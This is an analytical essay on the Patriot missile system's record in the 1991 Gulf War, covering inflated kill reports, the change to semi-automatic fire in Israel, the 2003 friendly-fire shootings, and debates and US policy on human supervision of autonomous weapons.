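The message cannot fully explain why crews reported so many successes. About three-quarters of the intercept attempts on the news videos were clear misses, and Lewis and Postol think many of these interceptors destroyed themselves after detecting nothing. The computer should have reported those as misses, yet the Army at first claimed 45 successes in 47 engagements. One possible reason is that the fuzes often detected debris trailing behind the Scud. Another is that batteries normally fired two interceptors at each target, so a crew whose computer reported one miss and one probable kill could still count the Scud as destroyed.

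Looking outside did not help much, since an interceptor that destroyed itself also produced a flash and a boom.

### What the units reported

Reuven Pedatzur (1992), in his statement to Congress, *The Israeli Experience Operating Patriot in the Gulf War*, describes batteries in Israel reporting hits during the "first days" of operation on Scuds that had flown on and exploded on the ground. He based his account on interviews with senior officers and with members of the Israeli team that studied the engagements. The House committee quotes the same passage as "first day", which would limit the false reports to 22 January, when Patriot engaged its first Scud in Israel. Pedatzur's own text is the better source for his words.

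Reports from Saudi Arabia reached the United States mostly by telephone. An officer responsible for air defence at the Army's training command entered them in a spreadsheet, along with information from the Pentagon and the Patriot project office. GAO investigators compared the spreadsheet with the notes of the calls. Davis told Congress that in several instances operators had reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had fired. In other cases, the notes described a Scud diverted from a defended area, but the spreadsheet listed a destroyed warhead, and some entries had no supporting notes.

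Operators could honestly report too many kills, because each piece of a broken Scud could register as a separate probable kill, and two batteries that engaged the same Scud could each report destroying it.

The officer who kept the spreadsheet was not surprised by its errors. He had made it to keep himself and the Army's air defence school up to date, and had not tried to check the reports. The Patriot project manager nevertheless used it after the war as evidence that Patriot had succeeded against about 70 per cent of the Scuds it engaged.

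The project manager's analysis also left out some interceptors. Davis gives a total of 159 launches, one more than the usual figure, and says that the analysis accounted for about 86 per cent of them:

159 × 0.14 ≈ 22 interceptors missing

An Army contractor gave the same number, 22, for interceptors launched at false targets. This may be a coincidence, but the analysis listed the interceptors launched at each Scud, so it would have left out any launched when there was no Scud.

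The Army's other main source was a study of damage on the ground. One engineer from its Ballistic Research Laboratory worked in Saudi Arabia for five days in February and 19 days in March. He reached each site days or weeks after the impact, when people had often filled in the crater and removed the debris. His draft covered about a third of the engagements in Saudi Arabia. He assumed that Patriot had destroyed a warhead unless someone had found damage, although some units had not looked for any. A photograph supposedly of a disabled warhead actually showed a fuel tank.

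A lack of damage was particularly weak evidence because many of these Scuds had fallen in the desert, the sea or thinly populated areas. The House committee found no fault with the crews and blamed the false reports mainly on the confusion of war, the computer's misleading messages and the lack of thorough ground searches in Saudi Arabia.

### Why so few recordings exist

A recording of the radar data could have shown which object the computer was tracking when an interceptor exploded. According to GAO, Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders declined to use portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.

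Lewis and Postol list only three engagements as digitally recorded, and all three were probably in Israel. Pedatzur says that two or three of the 17 engagements there were recorded. The Israelis had asked for recorders, but these came from Germany late in the war, and Pedatzur thinks there were between two and four of them. The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* reports that Patriot batteries in the war had no recorders. That may be true of the batteries in Saudi Arabia, but it conflicts with both accounts of those in Israel.

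The commanders' fear was understandable, since a shutdown during an attack would have left a city or base undefended. But going without recorders was also risky. The Israelis used recorders and shared their data with the Army. Two weeks before the Scud hit the barracks near Dhahran, those data showed the gradual loss of accuracy that later kept the battery there from firing.

Even good recordings could not have settled every case. In September 1992, Davis's office at GAO found that the data collected by Patriot's computers could not prove conclusively whether an interceptor had destroyed a warhead. One of the better signs of a hit was a Scud slowing suddenly with debris around it, but a Scud that broke up by itself would have looked much the same in the data.

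### How the Israelis checked

Israeli officers could quickly see that the reports of hits were wrong because the Scuds were landing in residential areas. The military posted squads with optical instruments on high ground to follow each missile until the warhead hit the ground. Other teams examined the sites soon afterwards and could easily tell warhead damage from damage caused by falling debris.

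The air force also set up a team of experts from its own ranks, the Defence Ministry and the arms industry. Representatives of Raytheon and the U.S. Army joined them. The team met every day to go through the previous night's engagements. It collected two kinds of video:

- **Inside the control vans**, cameras filmed the radar screen and the operators. The team installed them first in the two batteries with Israeli crews and later in those with American crews.
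- **Around Tel Aviv**, about ten optical and infrared cameras filmed the sky. Some came from the test ranges of Rafael, Israel's weapons development authority.

The spotters and ground teams could confirm that a warhead had exploded, and the cameras could help explain why. When a battery reported a hit but the warhead still came down, the experts could see how many targets had been on the screen and how far from the Scud the interceptor had exploded. They began to suspect that the Scud was breaking up and that the radar was treating several pieces as missiles. An amateur video later supported this.

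The method had limits. Cloud covered many of the engagements near Tel Aviv, according to Lewis and Postol. It was also easier to prove from a ground search that Patriot had failed than that it had succeeded, because some warheads failed to explode for reasons unrelated to Patriot. On 19 January, before any Patriot in Israel was operational, a Scud warhead hit a building in Tel Aviv without exploding and was recovered intact from a jewellery shop on the ground floor. If a battery had fired at that missile, the unexploded warhead would have looked like a successful intercept.

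Most of Pedatzur's sources are anonymous, which makes his account hard to check. He does name one, Major General Avihu Ben-Nun, who commanded the Israeli air force during the war. Ben-Nun also commanded all the Patriot batteries in Israel, including those with American crews, and decided how they operated. He told Pedatzur that Patriot had evidently hit only one warhead and that two other cases were unclear.

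### The night of 25 January

On 24 January, the team discussed launching the first interceptor slightly earlier so that it would reach the Scud at a higher altitude, perhaps before the Scud broke up. The experts did not yet know at what altitude the breakup occurred.

The next night, Iraq fired seven Scuds at Israel, six at the Tel Aviv area and one at Haifa. According to Pedatzur, each missile broke up, and the radars identified each as three or four separate targets. Batteries launched 27 interceptors and hit no warheads. If Pedatzur's sources are right, the newspaper report that Patriots had destroyed six of the seven Scuds was wrong.

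The batteries seem not to have fired at every target. Seven Scuds that each appeared as three or four targets make 21 to 28 targets, and firing two interceptors at each would have taken 42 to 56. The batteries fired 27, which was still 13 more than they needed to fire two at each Scud. Batteries in Riyadh had fired 18 extra interceptors in the attack of 21 January. If most of these 31 extra interceptors were fired at debris, the two nights account for about two-thirds of the 47 that batteries fired at debris in the whole war.

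Several interceptors also flew into the ground that night. Pedatzur counts four such impacts in Israel during the war, while the lowest figure Lewis and Postol heard from their Israeli contacts was eight. He blames a defect in the interceptors' self-destruct mechanism. The minimum altitude for interceptions went up soon afterwards.

Colonel Heebner told Congress that his American units had arrived in Israel with version 33 of the software. They had confidence in it, but it was "brand new to us". Within three days, he said, they found it was flawed, because its designers had prepared it for a different kind of missile. American and Israeli soldiers then made changes "based on their own ingenuity" that stopped the problems of 25 January.

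Heebner credits the soldiers with the fix, while Pedatzur credits the Israeli experts. Both groups may have contributed, since the team included Americans and the batteries' crews had to make the new procedure work. The fix Heebner described was probably the change of mode, because a crew could switch modes without rewriting any software. Lewis and Postol also connect his testimony with that change.

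### When did batteries change mode?

The accounts differ on the date, the place and even the name of the new mode:

| Source | Name of the mode | Where | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and Postol | Semi-automatic | Israel | From 26 January |
| Pedatzur | Manual | Israel | After the night of 25 January |
| Department of Defense | Manual | Patriot units in general | Later in the war, no date |

The first two accounts agree closely, and the difference in name is unimportant, since Pedatzur, like the Department, calls the Army's semi-automatic mode "manual".

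The Department of Defense may be describing a separate change in Saudi Arabia, since its study is about the Gulf theatre. It cites Simon (1996), *The Patriot Missile. Performance in the Gulf War Reviewed*, an article written five years after the war, and an Army summary called *Patriot TBM Engagement Modes*, dated 24 January 1991. TBM stands for tactical ballistic missile, a class that includes the Scud. The Department of Defense gives only the summary's title and date, so the summary may have ordered a change, proposed one or explained the options.

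The Army was already examining the choice of mode a day before the worst night in Israel, so the 27 launches there did not prompt it to start. If the summary did order a change, it may not have affected the batteries in Israel, because Ben-Nun decided which mode they used.

Three interceptors engaged debris over Riyadh on 28 January, which suggests that batteries there stopped using automatic mode later than those in Israel. Automatic mode could easily have fired them at debris, but so could an operator who chose the wrong tracks.

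### What did an operator now do?

Pedatzur describes the new procedure in most detail:

1. The battery stayed in manual mode, so the computer displayed a Scud but did not engage it.
2. When the radar detected the Scud at about 90 kilometres, well before it broke up, the operator locked the system onto it.
3. The computer chose the moment of launch and the path of the interceptors.
4. When the Scud broke up, the computer was supposed to keep following the warhead, because the warhead continued on nearly the same path as the intact missile while the other pieces slowed sharply.
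5. New tracks could appear on the screen, but the computer did not fire at them by itself.

The last step kept crews from wasting the interceptors that automatic mode would have fired at fragments. An operator who had tracked one incoming missile could reasonably assume that three new objects in the same place were pieces of it, and not fire at them. The Israeli experts had concluded from the videos of the screens that a skilled operator could make such judgements in the time available.

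That time was short. Pedatzur's detection distance is 20 kilometres less than the 110 used in the earlier calculation, which removes another nine or ten seconds:

25 to 29 seconds − 9 to 10 seconds ≈ 16 to 19 seconds

An operator therefore had less than 20 seconds to recognise the Scud and lock on without delaying the first launch. When several Scuds approached together, the operator had to do this for each one, and the battery would not fire at any Scud the operator overlooked.

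Lewis and Postol describe the change differently. They write that it allowed Patriot to engage only the fastest-falling object from the break-up, which was the warhead section. If this means that operators waited for the Scud to break up and then picked out the fastest piece, they would usually have had too little time. The recorder data later showed that the al-Hussein began to break up at 16 to 18 kilometres. On Lewis and Postol's model of its path, a Scud at 17 kilometres was about 17 seconds from the ground. Waiting three seconds for the pieces to separate would have left 14. An interceptor launched over Riyadh on 25 January with slightly less than 14 seconds left met its Scud at only 2.5 kilometres.

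Locking on early is therefore more likely to have been the standard procedure. Operators may have chosen the fastest object when the radar found a Scud late, or "choosing the fastest object" may just describe the intended result.

The Department of Defense says that the new mode let operators "decide when to fire". According to Pedatzur, the operator decided whether to fire and at which target, but the computer still set the timing. His account also differs from the Army's 1987 procedure for aircraft, in which the operator pressed the engage switch once the chance of a kill was good. The later software may have let an operator give the order early and leave the timing to the computer.

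### Did batteries fire less at debris?

The records do not divide the 47 launches at debris by date, but the total number of launches gives some idea. After subtracting about 24 launches at false targets, 134 interceptors remain for 47 engagements:

| Engagements | Interceptors | Scuds | Interceptors per Scud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riyadh, 21 January | 26 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Israel, 25 January | 27 | 7 | 3.9 |
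| All others | about 81 | about 36 | about 2.3 |

The table assumes that batteries engaged every Scud in the two large attacks. With the Army's later count of 44 engagements, the last figure becomes about 2.5. Both nights when batteries fired far more than two interceptors per Scud were before 26 January. But the last row also includes engagements from before that date, so the change of mode cannot fully explain the low average.

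For Israel, the videos catalogued by Lewis and Postol offer a more direct comparison. From 26 January, they show these numbers of interceptors, each time against a single Scud:

| Date | Interceptors seen |
|---|---|
| 26 January | 2 |
| 9 February | 3 |
| 11 February | 4 |
| 12 February | 1 |
| 19 February | 2 |

The average is 2.4 interceptors, compared with 3.9 on 25 January. The true difference may be smaller, because the 25 January figure counts every launch, while the cameras used for the later figure could have missed some. Batteries still sometimes fired more than two interceptors, with three on 9 February and four on 11 February. The extra launches may have been at debris, or the crews may have fired again at the warhead.

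The Riyadh videos suggest an improvement after 28 January. From 3 to 24 February, they show batteries firing the standard two interceptors at each of five Scuds, with no sign of extra launches at debris. This is only modest evidence, because the cameras recorded only a few of the 26 interceptors fired in the 21 January attack.

Part of the improvement could have come from Iraq's firing pattern. After 25 January, Scuds often arrived one at a time, so an operator had only one missile to follow and could more easily recognise the other objects as its debris. The sample is also small, because more than half of the war's engagements had taken place by the end of 25 January, and 85 per cent by 11 February.

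Together, the figures support Heebner's claim that the change ended the worst of the problem in Israel, but they do not show how many launches at debris it prevented.

### Why did the warheads still get through?

The new mode saved interceptors but did not make them more accurate. Pedatzur reports that the warheads remained untouched and that some interceptors missed by hundreds of metres. The Israelis asked for recorders for this reason.

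The recordings showed a fault that operators could not correct. As a Scud began to break up, the radar detected the target "stretching" and briefly lost it. Within two or three tenths of a second, the radar locked on again, but to the tail of the warhead section or the back of the missile. The computer could therefore follow the wrong piece even when the operator had chosen the right target.

The figures used earlier for a warhead and an imaginary piece of tank show how a small slip could become a large miss. The air slows the tank more sharply than the warhead, by about 30 times the acceleration of gravity, or roughly 300 metres per second squared. After 0.3 seconds, the distance between them is:

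½ × 300 × 0.3² ≈ 13 metres

The warhead and the tank would both still be well inside the 275-metre region that the computer searched. If the computer then followed the tank, its track would be about 460 metres behind the warhead after two seconds and 890 metres behind after three. The Christian Science Monitor reports that Theodore Postol put the median miss at 600 metres, which would fit such an error. At 17 kilometres, the thinner air would separate the pieces more slowly, so the track would take a little longer to fall about as far behind.

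The warhead also tumbled near the end of its flight, with accelerations of up to eight times gravity. At one turn per second, the rate Lewis and Postol estimated for the Scud filmed on 26 January, this acceleration would move the warhead in a circle with a radius of two metres. Tumbling could spoil a close interception but could not by itself explain a miss of hundreds of metres.

Even a correctly aimed interceptor could explode too late. Pedatzur reports that Patriot's warhead was effective up to a closing speed of about 2,100 metres per second, but an interceptor and an al-Hussein approached each other at 3,500 to 3,600 metres per second at an altitude of 12 kilometres. Lewis and Postol explain that a late explosion was useless because the fragments flew out at no more than 2,500 metres per second, too slow to catch a warhead that had already passed.

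The Israeli team recommended two changes to the software. One dealt with how warheads and fragments changed speed after a Scud broke up, and the other set off the interceptor earlier. Neither improved the results. On 19 February, a video showed an interceptor passing within a few metres of a Scud's warhead over Tel Aviv and exploding just afterwards. The warhead did not explode on the ground, and a defective Iraqi fuze was the suspected cause. According to Israeli military sources, whose account Pedatzur passed on to Lewis and Postol, the warhead showed no sign of damage from Patriot fragments.

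### Did the change of mode stop launches at false targets?

In principle, operators could have stopped many launches at false targets. A crew in semi-automatic mode could hold fire if a track appeared without a satellite warning and no other battery had seen it.

The switch in Israel probably does not explain why the launches in Saudi Arabia stopped. The last known launch at a false target in the Gulf theatre was on 23 January, three days before the switch.

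It might be explained by a change of mode in Saudi Arabia, if units there made one on 24 January, the date of the Army summary. But the radar shrouds and the software to counter false targets arrived at about the same time, and the Department of Defense presumes that these fixes solved the problem.

The engagement in Riyadh on 28 January gives this explanation some support. If the battery that fired at debris that night was still in automatic mode, crews there had gone five days without firing at a false target before they took back the decision to launch. The shrouds and the new software would then have been enough to stop launches at false targets. But no published record gives the battery's mode that night.

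## Can people supervise a weapon that leaves them seconds to decide?

From 26 January, operators in Israel had to order each engagement themselves. They had less than 20 seconds to judge each Scud, with only their own radar's picture to go on, yet they seem to have wasted fewer interceptors than automatic fire had. People who study Patriot and similar weapons disagree about how much control giving the order provides operators and whether anyone should rely on it.

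### Control through settings made in advance

Some writers argue that people exercise control earlier, when they test a weapon, choose its settings and decide where to switch it on. An essay on the website War on the Rocks argues that human control during operation is sometimes impossible, for example in a ship's self-defence system that reacts at superhuman speed, and at other times is an illusion that distracts people from better safeguards. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article that weighs human control against certifying weapons beforehand, adds that people under time pressure tend to overlook relevant information, so a machine may judge better than they do. Its example is the American F-15 pilots who shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994.

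Hawley accepts part of this argument. He thinks that near-autonomous fire is clearly necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive at once, because operators who distrust the computer and try to check everything could be overwhelmed. A simple division shows roughly where that point lies:

Scuds one operator can handle = time available ÷ time for each decision

With 18 seconds available and six seconds for each decision, an operator could handle three Scuds arriving together. Iraq seems to have prepared a last barrage of up to 29 missiles against Israel. That would have meant about five for each of the six batteries there, leaving less than four seconds for each decision. The Scuds that Iraq actually fired in February 1991 often came one at a time, so crews could do without automatic fire that month, though they might have needed it against the larger barrage.

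The people who set the defended zones saved many interceptors, because batteries let Scuds fall in the desert or the sea. But a setting can only exclude a problem that someone has foreseen, and nobody seems to have foreseen tracks with no object behind them.

Certification would have had the same problem. Patriot's designers had prepared for a different missile, and the Army changed the software six times during the conflict. A certificate issued in December 1990 would have been based on tests against the wrong target, and by February it would have applied to software that the batteries no longer used.

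### Practice and a real task

Hawley objects to automatic mode mainly because it turns operators into monitors, who have little to do for long periods and must then understand a situation and intervene within seconds. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley cites research showing that people in this position notice problems late, take longer to regain control and gradually lose the skills they need.

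About 18 Scuds reached the Riyadh area in the 40 days between the first Patriot launch and the last Scud, an average of less than one a day. Radar could detect each one for about a minute, so Scuds were visible for about 18 of the 57,600 minutes in that period, or one minute in 3,200.

Hawley argues that to use such a system safely, an army must accept that the system makes mistakes and let crews learn from experience when to trust it. Crews need long, practical training on difficult cases, but the Army mostly taught drills by rote. Engineers also need to test designs with skilled operators early enough to change the designs. Without these measures, he writes, a battery is "a de facto fully automated system" even with a crew at the controls.

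The experience in Israel supports him. Crews there faced difficult cases every few nights, experts reviewed each engagement the next day, and within days the batteries had a better procedure. Semi-automatic mode also gave operators a real task, since they had to recognise a Scud and lock on to it. A distracted operator let the battery fire at a false target in automatic mode, but let a real Scud through in semi-automatic mode. Both errors can do harm, and an army that expects many real missiles and few friendly aircraft might reasonably prefer to waste interceptors.

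More training would probably not have prevented the launch at Dhahran on 18 January. Instructors can only teach faults that they know about, and nobody seems to have known that signals entering the back of the radar could make a nonexistent falling missile appear on the screen. Hawley concedes that simulators are poor preparation for extreme situations. He has also become less confident in his own remedy. After 35 years, he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for people supervising such a system, and he thinks it may be unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably.

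### An operator who can only agree

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems and looked closely at four that had shot down civilian airliners or friendly military aircraft. They conclude that human control over such weapons has become meaningless in two senses. First, the systems are too fast and complex for operators to deliberate over a target. Second, as armed forces have handed more tasks to the computer, people have come to accept a smaller human role as normal. Operators are left with a job that is minimal but "impossibly complex", and they take the blame when it goes wrong.

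For control to mean something, Bode and Watts argue, an operator needs three things besides the ability to abort. Applied to 1991, their conditions separate the first launch from the later procedure in Israel:

| What an operator needs | Dhahran, 18 January | Israel, from 26 January |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of how the system picks targets and where it goes wrong | Probably very little, since the stray-signal fault had not come to light | Crews knew that Scuds broke up and that the radar showed the pieces as separate targets |
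| A grasp of the situation | Poor, because silence from the warning network could mean a failed radio link | Better, because Scuds often came singly and crews had seen several attacks |
| The capacity to question the computer's choice | A few seconds at most before the computer fired | Crews could leave a new track alone, and the computer would not fire at it |

The operators in Israel decided whether the battery fired and at which object, but they still depended on the radar, which could switch to the wrong piece after they had chosen the right target. They had little influence over what the interceptor reached.

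In manual mode, an operator could only accept or refuse a target. That is less control than the word "manual" suggests, but he could still prevent a mistake if he had a reason to refuse. In Israel, the reason came from people outside the system who had filmed the screens and examined the craters.

Bode and Watts want international law to make the three conditions binding limits on autonomous weapons. If such a law had applied in January 1991, it would probably have ruled out automatic mode on the first nights, because no crew yet understood how the weapon behaved against a Scud. Crews learned that mostly by firing at Scuds. They might have been able to learn lawfully in semi-automatic mode, but would have risked missing some missiles while operators were slow. Bode and Watts call stringent training necessary but acknowledge that it has limits.

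### Could the crew have used the missing satellite warning?

On 18 January, the battery at Dhahran fired without any satellite warning. Warnings normally came several minutes before the radar could find a Scud, so the crew could have known before the track appeared that no alert was in force, and did not need to use any of their half a minute to check. An American unit had logged Scuds in flight at 3:15, but a missile launched then would have landed more than an hour before the battery fired.

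A rule of "no warning, no launch" would have prevented this launch, and probably most of the others at false targets. False alarms would have weakened the rule only slightly. If each of the 60 or so that the Department of Defense counts lasted ten minutes, and all of them fell in the first eight days of the war, an alarm was in force for:

60 × 10 minutes = 10 hours out of 192, or about 5 per cent of the time

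On that basis, about one of the 20 false detections would have coincided with a false alarm by chance. The true number could be higher, since heavy bombing may have caused both kinds of error at once. Real attacks elsewhere also triggered alerts, so the rule would not have stopped the reported launch at King Khalid Military City on 23 January, which came minutes after Iraq had fired at Dhahran and Riyadh.

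The greater difficulty was that a crew could not trust silence, because the radio network did not reach every battery. Suppose that a crew considered a track equally likely to be real or false, and that one warning in five failed to arrive. If they heard nothing, the chance that the track was real fell from 50 per cent to:

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17 per cent

Whether 17 per cent is enough to justify a launch depends on the cost of each mistake. A crew should fire if:

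chance of a real Scud > cost of a mistaken launch ÷ (cost of a mistaken launch + benefit of firing at a real Scud)

On 18 January, soldiers expected chemical warheads, and the obvious loss from a mistaken launch was two interceptors, worth about $1.2 million. If the benefit of firing at a real Scud was 100 times that loss, a crew should have fired whenever the chance that the target was real exceeded about 1 per cent. Even a crew that had checked for a warning and heard nothing should then have fired. If a mistaken launch could kill a friendly pilot, the harm might be about equal to the benefit. The threshold would then be 50 per cent, and the missing warning would be a good reason to hold fire. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show why a sensible crew could ignore the missing warning in 1991 and why the same habit became dangerous later.

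So the crew had time to check for an alert, provided that a rule already required it. The battalion could have kept its batteries in semi-automatic mode, or under a hold if the missile software allowed one, until an alert arrived. It would then have had several minutes to release them. This would also have required radios reliable enough for crews to take silence as a sign that no alert had been sent. Without such a rule, an operator in automatic mode had to remember the missing alert, doubt the track and stop the launch during the countdown, if the settings included one.

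A second radar could have served as another check, because signals leaking into one Patriot radar would not necessarily produce the same track on a neighbour's screen. But this check took time during the engagement, since the crew or the battalion's computer had to compare tracks after the object appeared.

### A screen with no target

Supervision failed in the opposite way on 25 February, when a Scud hit the barracks near Dhahran. The clock error made the computer search in the wrong place, so no target appeared for an operator to approve. GAO identifies the battery as Alpha Battery, which protected the air base, so it was probably the same one that had fired at nothing there on 18 January. In principle, an outside warning could have helped here too. Restarting the computer took only 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock error to zero, so a crew with the usual six or seven minutes' notice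 could have restarted in time if it had known that a restart was necessary. On 21 February the Army's Patriot project office had told users that "very long run times" could shift the radar's search area, but it didn't specify how long was too long, because its officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose targets. The office had released corrected software on 16 February, but it didn't reach Dhahran until the 26th, the day after the attack.

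### Learning from the wrong results

Supervisors also need to find out whether their decisions were right. In 1991 the computer's probable-kill message often misled them. The Israelis could correct it with spotters, cameras and inspections of impact sites, and batteries there changed mode within four days of their first engagement. In Saudi Arabia the Army had no comparable way to check, and batteries in Riyadh were still firing at debris on 28 January. Other differences between the two countries may have contributed, but it is hard to see how crews could have corrected their mistakes while the computer was reporting probable kills.

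This weakens Hawley's advice to build trust gradually through experience. The crew at Dhahran received official credit for destroying a Scud on 18 January. They learned from that experience that the battery could find and destroy a missile that the satellites had missed.

The Army as a whole may have drawn a similar conclusion. Hawley writes that it left the war "very full of itself" about Patriot, and that this pride led to complacency and then to unwarranted trust in automatic mode. In 1992, the House Committee on Government Operations had warned that inaccurate assessments of Patriot could endanger American soldiers in later wars. The committee was worried about batteries missing enemy missiles, but in the next war with Iraq they hit friendly aircraft.

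### The shootings of 2003

During the American-led invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* describes a third incident, in which a battery mistakenly tracked another American fighter and the fighter's pilot bombed a radar in response.

The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. Batteries had no general air defence role in this war, but they were allowed to defend themselves against such missiles, so the crew fired within the rules.

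Commanders then wanted what Hawley calls a "second look", so they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until someone switched a launcher to ready. This resembles the rule that could have prevented the launch of 18 January, because in both a person holds fire until there is better evidence.

Human supervision failed when a false ballistic missile track appeared on the screen. Investigators later traced the track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's control van, ordered the launchers to ready, according to Hawley. He only meant to prepare for a possible engagement, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so his order caused the first available launcher to fire. He either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

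The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that carries its own seeker and destroys a target by hitting it. It searched for the ballistic missile but found the F/A-18 instead. In 1991, a PAC-2 sent after a false target usually found nothing and self-destructed. The same kind of error was more dangerous with the PAC-3 because it was better at finding something to hit.

An Army board of inquiry recommended an official reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch and had not done so. Hawley considers this judgment hindsight. He believes that the crews in both shootings did what the Army had trained them to do, and that the crew that hit the F/A-18 may not have been sure it had engaged an aircraft.

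The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, published a summary of its own inquiry. Its task force included David Heebner, by then a retired general, who had commanded the American Patriot units in Israel in 1991. It found three main shortfalls:

- The coded radio system that identifies friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises.
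- Different air defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield.
- Patriot's procedures, displays and software did not suit the war. Operation was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

The board thought that such a design would be needed against heavy missile attacks. In 2003 batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. With about 60 batteries in the field, even a very reliable system had many chances to make a mistake. If every battery had observed every flight once:

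41,000 × 60 ≈ 2.5 million observations

One error per million observations would then produce two or three dangerous misidentifications. Most batteries were too far away to detect most flights, but a single flight could give a nearby radar many chances to misclassify it.

Better identification codes might have saved the Tornado. They would probably have done less for the F/A-18 because, according to Hawley, the battery fired at a track that didn't correspond to any aircraft. The board's recommendation for more operator involvement applies more directly to that case, as long as operators know which mode their batteries are in.

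### Which lessons had the Army kept?

Vane asked Hawley's employer, the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, to study the human side of the shootings. By the laboratory's count, two of the 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were friendly fire. Those two were against aircraft and the other nine were against missiles. Hawley concluded that the Army had trusted the system naively, had not prepared its crews to oversee it, and had not recognised that supervising a nearly autonomous weapon is a different job from operating one.

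Hawley had made much the same argument in 1992, in an unpublished paper that he showed to the people who developed Patriot and its training, but they did not take his advice. After the shootings, a senior warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. This is Hawley's own account and it vindicates him, so some caution is sensible, but the Defense Science Board independently found the same excessive trust in the software.

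| What the 1991 war had shown | Situation in 2003 |
|---|---|
| Requiring an operator's order could prevent mistaken launches | Largely lost, since batteries again relied on automatic mode |
| Stray signals could look like a ballistic missile | Not fully absorbed, since interference produced another false track and the battery fired |
| A battery needed reliable links to other sources of information | Still unsolved, with weak connections even to some battalion headquarters |
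| The interceptor needed improvement against ballistic missiles | Kept, with an upgraded PAC-2 and the new PAC-3 |

The board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. These missiles were slower than the al-Hussein and did not break up, so crews did not face the debris problem again.

Some skills had declined because of the lessons the Army drew from the 1991 war. The Army acknowledged in a briefing, reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that their ability to keep track of everything else in the air had "atrophied". Hawley adds that the Army reduced its crews' training and experience after 1991.

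Immediately after the second shooting, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, overcorrected. It withdrew the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence and required its own approval for each launch. A ballistic missile would often have arrived before the approval came. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, and it was luck that no more missiles came.

The Army later added oversight to firing decisions, included cases like those of 2003 in training and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short. Soldiers also moved to other jobs before they became proficient, and similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

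### The American rule on supervised weapons

Hawley writes that for about 20 years American air defence systems had to remain under "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. In practice, he writes, it could mean little more than having a person at the controls.

The main American policy is now the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes its definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises, and a Patriot battery in automatic mode fits it. Horowitz's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) points out that the directive does not require a human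 in the loop, a person who must approve each engagement.

The 2012 version of the Department of Defense policy allowed supervised weapons to select and engage targets other than people in local defence, to stop attacks that were very fast or involved large numbers. It covered static defence of manned installations and weapons on board manned vehicles, ships or aircraft. The 2023 directive keeps supervised weapons as a category and still allows this kind of defence.

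A battery guarding the air base at Dhahran in 1991 would have fitted the older wording well. A whole city less clearly counts as a manned installation. The ban on selecting people as targets would not have protected the pilot of the F/A-18, because the computer had selected a missile that did not exist.

It is also unclear how to classify a weapon with both automatic and semi-automatic modes. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the American definitions depend mainly on the operator's role rather than the technology's sophistication. By that test, a Patriot crew can turn an autonomous weapon into a semi-autonomous one by changing a setting. But the definition of an autonomous weapon also covers any weapon that "can" fire without further intervention, and a battery in semi-automatic mode still has that ability. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous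 Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people still cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

The rule may soon change. According to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, apparently without a new public text.

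The armed forces' guidance on choosing targets has already moved in the same direction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revision that covers future systems in which artificial intelligence "initiates actions with human monitoring". The revision presents this as a step beyond current practice, in which a person initiates the action. Patriot's automatic mode worked in much the same way in 1991, with 1970s computing and no artificial intelligence in the modern sense. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", which would not be true of a launch in automatic mode.

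### Friendly fire and missed attacks since 2024

Recent cases show that requiring a person to fire does not prevent misidentification. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* quotes the American command's statement that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during an attack by aircraft, missiles and drones. Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification*, citing the Wall Street Journal, attributes the shootings to a Kuwaiti F/A-18 that fired three missiles after the F-15s appeared on local radar. If so, it was a pilot, not a missile battery's crew, who three times made the same kind of mistake as the pilots over northern Iraq in 1994.

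An American investigation into an earlier case gives more support to Hawley's view. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one of the Navy's own F/A-18s over the Red Sea. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that investigators traced the error to a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Both had also contributed to the Patriot shootings of 2003.

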